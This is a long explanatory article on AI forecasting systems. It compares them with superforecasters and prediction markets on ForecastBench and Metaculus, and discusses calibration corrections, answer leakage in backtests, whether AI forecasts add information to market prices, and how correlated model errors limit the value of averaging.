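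A supervisor agent then reconciles the ten forecasts. It lists the points on which they disagree, runs new searches to settle them, proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten. This worked better than asking a language model to read all ten forecasts and give a final answer. That model gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the plain average.

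The last step corrects for timidity. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. Alur and colleagues suspect that this comes from training in which people rate the models' answers. Their correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of the forecast *p* by a constant to get a new forecast *p*′:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = √3 × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

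The correction changes a forecast of 70% to 81% and one of 95% to 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The researchers took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work and did not fit it to their test questions. Fitting it would have made the result look better than it should. The correction still assumes that the system is underconfident. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected score only if events the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

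The table shows how the scores on the 498 questions fell as the researchers added each step, with two human groups for comparison.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Median of about 49 members of the public | 0.1451 |
| System without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs and the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Median of about eight superforecasters | 0.1110 |
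| Full system, including the correction | 0.1076 |

The full system's lead over the superforecasters is too small to distinguish from chance, and without the final correction it would have been slightly behind them. Groups of people also tend to make forecasts that are too timid, so Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters, using the constant that worked best for them. The system remained ahead. However, the ForecastBench questions were fairly easy. On 322 contracts from a busy prediction market, the system did worse than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111.

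This process takes little time or money. FutureSearch's forecast of respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8. Within two minutes, its system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites.

### ForecastBench and the July 2026 finding

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the only large benchmark that includes superforecasters. It has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. A typical one might ask whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off political events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that each round has 250 questions of each kind.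 Entrants see the current market price with each market question, so they can copy it.

Dataset questions test the ability to look up large amounts of data and work out base rates, which machines do quickly, while market questions more often require judgment about something that has not happened before.

The human scores come from a survey in July 2024, and the AI systems now on the leaderboard have answered none of the same questions. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for difficulty, which it estimates from how well other forecasters did on each question. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that in 2024 superforecasters scored 0.08 and a reference model 0.12 on the same questions. In 2026 a new system scores 0.05 and the reference model 0.09 on a different set. The new system and the superforecasters each beat the reference model by 0.04, so the adjustment treats them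 as equally accurate. The method works as long as a lead of 0.04 reflects the same difference in skill on both sets. It might not, because forecasters' scores tend to be closer together on easy questions.

ForecastBench also publishes an index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097, 0.097 and 0.138.

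In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one it observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability, called a p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from Elon Musk's xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

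A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the data are too noisy to show a difference between them. A small but real human lead could easily produce a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's 0.41 is better evidence of parity because the observed gap was tiny.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. AI had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. This progress was slightly faster than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended the trend and projected overall parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

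The institute listed several caveats to the July finding. Its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as more time passes since the 2024 survey, and rankings may change as more questions resolve. The margins of error for many entries also overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with a machine lead.

### Live contests between people and bots

Metaculus runs a contest in which AI systems and professional forecasters forecast the same events over the same period, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different questions. In the spring of 2026, 173 AI systems, or "bots", forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", answered a third of the questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the Pros into one team and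 the ten best bots into another, mainly by taking the median of each team's probabilities.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table lists each season's average score, from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts that average into the bot team's typical forecast for an event that happened and that the Pros had put at 70%.

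| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent forecast when the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

For the first year, the bots made no visible progress against the Pros. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, an outside study by Janna Lu from July 2025, similarly found that leading models were apparently more accurate than a human crowd but well behind superforecasters. The gap between bots and Pros then almost closed within a year. In the summer of 2026, the Pros' lead was so small that, if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

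In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on many of the others. Nine of the ten Pros had a higher total score than any bot in the spring, and four of them did in the summer.

Bots have also risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's own analyses, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th in the summer of 2025 and 23rd that autumn. A more specialised bot from Preseen came third in the spring of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August, bots held first place and four other places in the top ten of the summer tournament. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now works with Preseen and so has a stake in whether they can.

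These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, and it is less certain how well the systems do on other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites experts who think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People and machines have both done badly at forecasting AI itself. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year.

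### Old baselines, lucky entries and leaked answers

The human baseline is the weakest part of the ForecastBench comparison. The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026 but had not released a result by early December. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if machines matched them, argues in *Not So Fast* that a new round would "merely reset the clock" on the same flaw. Any one-off survey does go out of date, but Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting Pros afresh for each season's questions, and it also found humans and machines almost level.

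Good Judgment supports its case with a recent interest-rate decision. Its superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the AI system's was below 90%, and the cut happened. But forecasts of 100% and 90% differ by only 0.01 in Brier score when the event happens, and the company chose the example itself.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that ForecastBench is unfair to AI models. ForecastBench compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its typical member. The leading systems now combine many of their own forecasts, which removes most of this disadvantage.

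Luck can also inflate a system's rank, especially when companies enter several versions and publicise the one that does best. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, according to Dominus. If twenty equally good and independent systems took part, the luckiest would on average look about 1.9 standard errors better than it really was, which is nearly enough to pass the usual test of significance. A high rank on one leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a system is better than its rivals.

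Metaculus guards against this by choosing its bot team by how well bots do on questions that the Pros do not answer. A bot that made the team by luck would be no more likely than any other to get lucky on the questions both groups answer. A single fluke also would not explain Cassi's results, because its bot was sixth of the 173 in the spring contest, fourth in the summer Cup on 20 August and first among AI systems on ForecastBench.

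The most serious doubts concern backtests, in which researchers ask a system to "forecast" events that have already happened. A backtest gives results at once, but they are valid only if the system cannot find out the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to ensure. The model may have learned the outcome in training, and a search engine may return articles from after the supposed date of the forecast. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless-looking search for an analysis of the stock could bring up an article stating that it had. Excluding later articles from the search does not fully solve the problem, because websites update old pages and page dates are often wrong.

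The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects every resolved question of the form "Will this happen before 2040?" All of them must have resolved to "yes", because none can resolve to "no" until 2040. A system that learned this pattern would appear to be a very good forecaster.

Bridgewater's result in the table of 498 questions came from a backtest, so Alur and colleagues checked the search results for leaks, meaning information from after the cutoff. They had a language model flag suspicious results and checked 502 results by hand. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks. The risk per forecast is higher because one forecast uses many searches. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecast based on ten searches would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one.

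The leaks seem to have had little effect on the score, which changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 after everything the language model flagged was removed. But the model missed some leaks. In the hand-checked sample, it caught 16 and missed nine. A more reassuring test came in August 2025, when the researchers ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference too small to mean much on so few questions. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time.

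Leaked answers cannot explain the 2026 results, because the current ForecastBench rounds and the Metaculus contests use questions about events that had not happened when the forecasts were made. Claims based only on backtests deserve more suspicion, especially when they come from companies that sell the system.

### Is there room to improve on people?

Some events are so uncertain that no amount of skill would help much in forecasting them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that geopolitical forecasting is mostly like this and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams, and especially when the teams have simple automated tools.

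If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event whose true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Skill can reduce the first term to zero, but not the second. Superforecasters average about 0.097 on ForecastBench. If nearly all of that comes from the second term, machines could barely beat them, but if a third comes from the first, machines could do much better. Nobody can observe *q*, so we can't tell from human scores alone how much comes from each term.

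The main weakness in the argument is that *q* depends on what a forecaster can find out. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic PDFs to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. The winner of an election is hardly uncertain to someone who has read the official results. A machine that can read in half an hour what would take a person a week may therefore have a lower minimum error than a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people with simple tools can close much of that gap, and de Neufville agrees that top forecasters already use AI for research.

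Astral Codex Ten compares their prediction with a trend. AI models have been improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. The essay estimated that the best specialised systems were at about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for the Pros. If the trend continues, the systems will reach about 42 by July 2027, well ahead of the Pros. The bots' change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer doesn't show whether the prediction or the trend is right, because it is small enough to be chance and would fit either a slower climb or a plateau at the human level.

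Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be tested by seeing whether the bots' score keeps rising after it passes zero. In the spring results, scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a season of roughly 100 shared questions would probably be enough to detect a five-point lead. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 650 questions, or more than six seasons. If bots beat the Pros by five points or more on political questions in several consecutive seasons, the prediction will have been wrong. It will look right if the score stays close to zero through 2028 while the underlying models continue to improve at other tasks. For a fair test, the human team should be free to use AI for research.

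## How much AI forecasts add to the prices and polls they read

An AI forecaster can score well by copying a market price. If it reads a price of 76 cents and answers 76%, it gets the same Brier score as the market, and a reader who has already seen the price learns nothing new. The answer may still help someone who would never have looked up the price. But a journalist who reports that the markets and the AI both put the chance at 76% is counting the same evidence twice. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI forecasts add to the prices they read, and have so far found little or no gain in busy markets.

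### The score for copying the price

The price-copying baseline is the score a forecaster would get by repeating the market price in its prompt. It is most useful for ForecastBench's market questions, since entrants see the current price with each one. (Some of the source platforms publish crowd forecasts instead of prices, but the logic is the same.)

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5, then the top-ranked model on these questions, was mostly copying the market prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. The institute attributed GPT-4.5's lead over several newer models to this copying.

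In August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus calculated how well copying scores on the benchmark's index. The table covers only market questions and adds the equivalent Brier scores.

| Forecast on market questions | Index (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
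| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price in their prompts, the benchmark's own models did little better than answering 50% every time. Adding the price improved their score by more than 16 points, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. That price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so a system that looked up the latest one could gain another point or so without any forecasting skill. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored higher than they would have by copying either price.

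Dominus then tested 527 entries one at a time and found that 442 did clearly worse than the market price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median passed the usual test for being better than the price. An entry exactly as good as the price has a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and about 90 entries could have been level with the price, so luck alone would produce about two passes. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the price.

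Dominus still takes these two results seriously, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. Each result looks convincing on its own, because a forecaster no better than the price would do as well as the superforecasters about 1.7% of the time and as well as Cassi's system about 0.4% of the time. Dominus's reason holds for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's organisers recruited in 2024 as a standard of comparison. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the organisers singled out in July 2026 because it ranked first on largely the same questions.

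The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests, because it compared the 442 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, not the older price in their prompts. Against the older price, 75% of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a copy of that price. Many questions also left little room for improvement, since half had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Copying a well-calibrated price of 97% gives an expected Brier score of 0.029, so even perfect foresight could improve the expected score by only that much.

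One anonymous system in the top 30 came within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. It may have copied the price, but a forecaster who read the same news as the traders would often come close to it too, especially on questions that were almost settled.

### A test for added value

Ranking forecasters by how far they beat the market would not show which of them had new information. Vaticinus Research (2026) points out in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that subtracting the market's score from everyone's score on the same questions leaves the ranking unchanged. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price beat all 130 model set-ups, and 14 of the best 15 had the price in their prompts. Ranking the set-ups by their edge over the market would have put whichever one copied the price best at the top.

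A better test asks whether someone who already has the price should move it after seeing the AI forecast. Using questions that have resolved, a researcher finds the weight *w* that makes this mixture most accurate:

mixture = (1 − *w*) × price + *w* × AI forecast.

This amounts to regressing the outcomes on both the AI forecast and the price. The AI forecast adds nothing to the price if its best weight, *w*, is zero, and contains information the price lacks if *w* is clearly different from zero.

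An AI forecaster can be less accurate than a market price and still improve it. Suppose a market prices 200 events at 70%, and 140 of them happen. The AI gives 85% to half of the events and 55% to the other half. If 70 events happen in each half, the AI's disagreements with the market were noise, and the best weight *w* on its forecasts is zero. If 75 happen in the first half and 65 in the second, the AI was right about the direction of its disagreements but exaggerated their size. Its Brier score is 0.2175, worse than the market's 0.21. A mixture with *w* = 1/3 gives 75% and 65%, which match the observed frequencies, and scores 0.2075.

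Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let *d* be the AI forecast minus the price, and *e* the price minus the outcome. Writing E for an average over questions, the best weight and the resulting improvement in Brier score are

*w* = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²] and improvement = (E[*de*])² / E[*d*²].

The AI forecast helps if it tends to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. A forecast that consistently erred the other way would also help, if given a negative weight. Large disagreements with the price don't help if they are unrelated to the market's mistakes.

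The estimated weight can be unreliable for a single system. When Vaticinus Research ranked models by a similar coefficient on two random halves of the questions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The test works better on large groups of forecasts.

### Where AI forecasts add something

Alur and colleagues ran the test on Bridgewater's system, which they blocked from visiting the main prediction-market websites. On the 322 busy contracts, each sampled on five dates, the best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 (plausible range 0.12 to 0.47) and the price a weight of 0.67. The mixture had a Brier score of 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone.

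When the system's forecasts were combined with the market price on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system received a weight of 0.87, and the combination did slightly worse than the system alone. On 1,750 markets still open in August 2025, the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points, so it was not reproducing the market indirectly.

But the two weights come from backtests, and leaked answers would especially distort this test. An article published after the forecast date contains information that the price could not have reflected, so a leak looks like added value. Alur and colleagues found few leaks, but the improvement on the busy contracts was only 0.005.

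Tiwari and colleagues compared four much weaker models, without web search, with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. They first corrected the existing forecasts for consistent over- or underconfidence, so that the language models would not get credit for that correction. The best language model scored 0.0946 alone, against 0.0757 for the existing forecasts (lower is better). Combining all the sources lowered the score to 0.0732, about 3% better than the existing forecasts alone.

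Most of that gain came from questions that few people had forecast. The researchers sorted market and crowd questions into four groups by number of participants or amount of trading. The average combined weight on the language models was 0.20 in the least active group and 0.03 in the most active. The combination improved the Brier score by 0.0037 on the play-money market Manifold and by 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A later set of 1,173 questions showed a similar overall gain, but with too much uncertainty to rule out no gain.

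The models in this study made their forecasts without seeing the existing number. When the researchers showed it to them first, the value of combining their forecasts with that number fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A newsroom that wants a second opinion on a market price should therefore get the AI's forecast before telling it the price, and should stop it from looking the price up.

Vaticinus Research, whose staff build forecasting systems, ran the largest test, covering 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. It measured how much more probability a forecaster would have given to what happened by using both the model's forecast and the price, rather than the price alone. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses to compare bots with Pros, the gain was about 0.1 points. The gain did not grow over two years of new models, from GPT-3.5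 to the GPT-5 series. Superforecasters added about 9 points in the only round they entered.

Most of these models had no live search, so the result is weak evidence about complete AI forecasters. The systems outside teams entered, several of which searched the web, added about 0.4 points on average, but that gain disappears if the best round is excluded.

The figure of 9 points for superforecasters is probably too high. On 56 questions, their median had a Brier score of 0.087, against 0.131 for the older market price that Vaticinus Research used. Dominus used the newer price and, on 57 questions from the same round, got 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market. More than half of their lead over the older price seems to come from ten days of news, which the benchmark's models without search could not read. The remaining lead of 0.017 is the best evidence that skilled people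 add something to a market, but its error range is 0.002 to 0.035.

These results are consistent with each other if the added information comes mainly from research. A language model without search can add little to the price in a busy market, because the traders have seen more recent news. An AI forecaster is more likely to add something if it searches well or if few traders have studied the question.

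### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls against leaked answers. According to a July 2026 summary by Good Judgment, which sells competing forecasts, the system did about as well as the market. Copying the market's forecasts would have produced about the same result.

The system's written explanations suggest that it was partly copying the markets. Its rationale for the April 2026 meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its listed starting points were Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into odds. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

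Markets are hard to beat on Fed rate decisions. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study which found that Kalshi's traders also outperformed professional forecasters. If the market's favourite always wins, a rival can score better only by giving the same favourite a higher probability or backing it earlier.

Human superforecasters seem to have improved on market prices. A *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market*, found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market* reports that the newspaper also found them more accurate in 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed that year, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly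 changed their forecasts, and the Fed kept raising rates.

Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers could not have resisted such a swing. This criticism is fair for the system the newspaper tested, but a developer can block the trackers, as Bridgewater did. The test was also small, with only about fourteen decisions because the Federal Reserve's committee meets eight times a year. Most of those decisions were probably easy to predict by the week of the meeting.

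### From polls to prices to AI forecasts

Election market prices also draw mainly on polls. Several political scientists told Croucher before the 2026 midterms that markets largely reflect the polls. Alan Abramowitz of Emory University thinks they mostly follow polls and pundits. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thinks prices reflect how bettors interpret the polls and other clues, such as early voting. These views fit Erikson and Wlezien's finding that election-eve prices added nothing to the polls once scientific polling existed. Erikson and Wlezien's discounted polls also predicted the winner better than the Iowa market's prices 87% of the time, partly because traders overpaid for long shots.

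An AI forecaster that searches for the odds on a Senate race will find polls, models built on polls, ratings by analysts who read polls, and prices set by traders who read all of these. If it treats them as independent evidence, it will be overconfident. Suppose the polls justify moving from even odds to a 76% chance, and traders have set the price at 76% only because of those polls. A forecaster that treated the polls and the price as independent would add their log-odds, 1.15 + 1.15 = 2.30, and arrive at 91%.

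Polling errors spread the same way. Gelman told Croucher that public polls overstated Democratic support by an average of two or three points in 2016, 2020 and 2024. According to one projection that Croucher cites, an error of that size would have left the Senate under Republican control in 2026. The polls, the markets and any AI forecaster that relied on them would then all have been wrong, and their agreement beforehand would have given false confidence. The surveys that Wedgewood Polls invented entered at the polling stage, and FiftyPlusOne caught the firm only after they had spread.

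Wheeler's ten chatbots illustrate the same dependence. They agreed on a Democratic Senate when they could read the polls, but split six to four when they couldn't. Wheeler attributes their agreement to reading the same few websites. The evidence is weak, since the six-to-four split could easily be chance.

Traders and AI systems both find information outside existing prices and polls. The French trader who bet on Trump in 2024 paid for his own surveys, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Information like this gives an AI forecast a chance of adding something to the market price, but it too exists only because someone counted votes or ran a survey.

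### What an AI forecaster would lose without its sources

Alur and colleagues measured part of this loss by taking prices and web search away from Bridgewater's system on the 76 market questions.

| What the forecast used | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model with neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price, no search | 0.103 |
| The price alone, without a language model | 0.096 |
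| Language model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Language model with both | 0.075 |

Removing the market price worsened the system's score by 0.010, removing search worsened it by 0.028, and removing both worsened it by 0.041. News can replace much of the information in a price, since traders read the news too. But the system may still have seen some prices, because blocking an exchange's website does not remove articles that quote its odds. The loss could therefore be greater than 0.010 if the markets disappeared.

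*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the text of each question. On questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.216. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because nobody knows that share in advance, but their lead was small, and the newer Claude versions did no better than the older ones. A better model may draw better conclusions from the same facts, but it cannot supply missing information, such as the result of a poll that nobody took.

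If election polls became scarcer, a well-calibrated AI forecaster would have to give less confident odds. In the earlier example, a candidate with a 3-point lead has an 88% chance of winning, which falls to 72% when the margin of error doubles. The forecaster's expected Brier score would rise from about 0.11 to about 0.20, even if it used the remaining polls perfectly.

If fewer polls were conducted, users might not notice the loss of information, because markets would still display prices and AI forecasters that rely on those prices would still return precise numbers. Betting markets did a good job of forecasting elections before scientific polling began, but bettors then gathered their own information and could profit from it. An AI forecaster that had learned to rely on prices would be accurate only as long as enough traders kept gathering their own information.

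The loss would also vary by subject. An AI forecaster can look up share prices and official statistics such as inflation. It is much more vulnerable on a close Senate race, because the best evidence of how people will vote comes from polls that organisations pay to run.

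## What pooling gains when forecasters make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts a single AI forecast can ask several systems and average their answers, as Bridgewater's system does with its own ten runs. Averaging helps little when the forecasters err in the same direction on the same questions, as language models often do.

### Two ways to average

Suppose three forecasters give an event 60%, 70% and 90%. The linear average of these probabilities is 73%. The other common method averages the log-odds, which are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. Their mean is 1.15, which converts back to 76%. Confident forecasts count for more with this method because the step from 90% to 99% is much larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 59%.

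Both averages may be too cautious if the forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose all three began at 50%, and each then learned something the others did not know. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so someone who knew all three would have log-odds of 0.41 + 0.85 + 2.20 = 3.45, or a probability of 97%. If the three had instead read the same article, adding would count the article three times, just as adding polls to a market price based on them counts the polls more than once. A forecast of about 76% would then be reasonable.

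Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived a rule for the cases in between. It assumes *N* equally good, calibrated forecasters who started from 50%. The correlation ρ between their log-odds, measured separately for events that happened and events that did not, shows how much their evidence overlaps. The rule is

pooled log-odds = (sum of the log-odds) / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

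| Correlation ρ | Pooled forecast from 60%, 70% and 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 1 | 76% |

If the forecasters started from a known base rate other than 50%, the rule must count it only once. With a base rate of 60% and independent evidence, the pooled forecast is 93%, whereas counting the base rate three times would give 97%.

This is the main reason organisers often push a crowd's average away from 50%, a step forecasters call extremizing. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a further reason from earlier research. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so a person who should say 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards, and these errors pull the average towards the middle.

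Extremizing makes pooled forecasts worse if the forecasters are already too confident. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models, without web access, to forecast 94 questions from the play-money market Manifold, all resolved after the models' training data ended. The linear average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and the log-odds average scored even worse.

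### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

The benefit of averaging follows from the variance of the errors. Let each of *N* forecasters have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The average contains *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, all divided by *N*²:

variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*.

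An average of *M* independent forecasters has variance σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of forecasters:

N_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten forecasters with ρ = 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones (10/7.3). With ρ = 0.40, they are equivalent to about 2.2 (10/4.6). As *N* grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand forecasters with ρ = 0.70 are equivalent to only 1.43.

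| Correlation ρ | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

The idea is older than language models. Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples in which neighbours give similar answers, and Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kahn's rule multiplies the average log-odds by N_eff. Bridgewater's correction multiplies them by √3, or about 1.73, which is the value of N_eff for ten forecasters with a correlation of about 0.53.

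*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains ρ as the share of each forecaster's error variance that comes from a common source. If ten agents read the same faulty poll, averaging their forecasts tends to cancel their individual misreadings but leaves the poll's error in place. Ten agents with ten separate polls would have ten times the information of one agent.

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally good and that their errors average zero. If every forecaster overestimates every event's probability by ten percentage points, the average is also ten points too high, but ρ is unchanged, because adding a constant to every forecast does not affect correlation.

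### Copies of one model, and models from different companies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on groups of language models. The traders in its simulated market were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten agents traded in random order for three rounds, seeing the current price before each trade. An agent bought the answer it favoured if its stated confidence in that answer was above the price, and it staked more of its money when the gap was wider. Agents began with $100 and kept their winnings through 50 questions.

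The researchers marked each agent right or wrong on every question and compared the records. The correlation between copies was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent working alone. The market's margin of error was about five points, so this shows no gain from pooling but does not show a loss. Larger groups were not clearly better in a separate test, where accuracy was 67.6% with 5 agents, 68.0% with 10, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40.

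Adding more copies of a model does not help, because the model tends to get the same questions wrong each time. If it answers a question wrongly 80% of the time, the majority vote of three copies will be wrong about 90% of the time, and the majority vote of a larger group will be wrong even more often.

Seeing the same prices could have made the agents more alike, but copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68 when they answered alone, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between the four model families was 0.40.

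Begin and colleagues blame much of the agreement between copies on preference tuning, a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the preferred one. They compared three pairs of models from before and after this stage, two from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 series and one from researchers at Princeton.

| Model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
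|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before tuning, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors, so part of the increase in its error correlation may only mean that it began to favour particular answers. The Tulu comparisons are better evidence. The proposed explanation is that tuning concentrates a model's answers on a few favourites, so copies sampled separately still agree. Sampling randomness has a smaller effect. Raising the setting that controls it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy from 71.2% to 69.3%.

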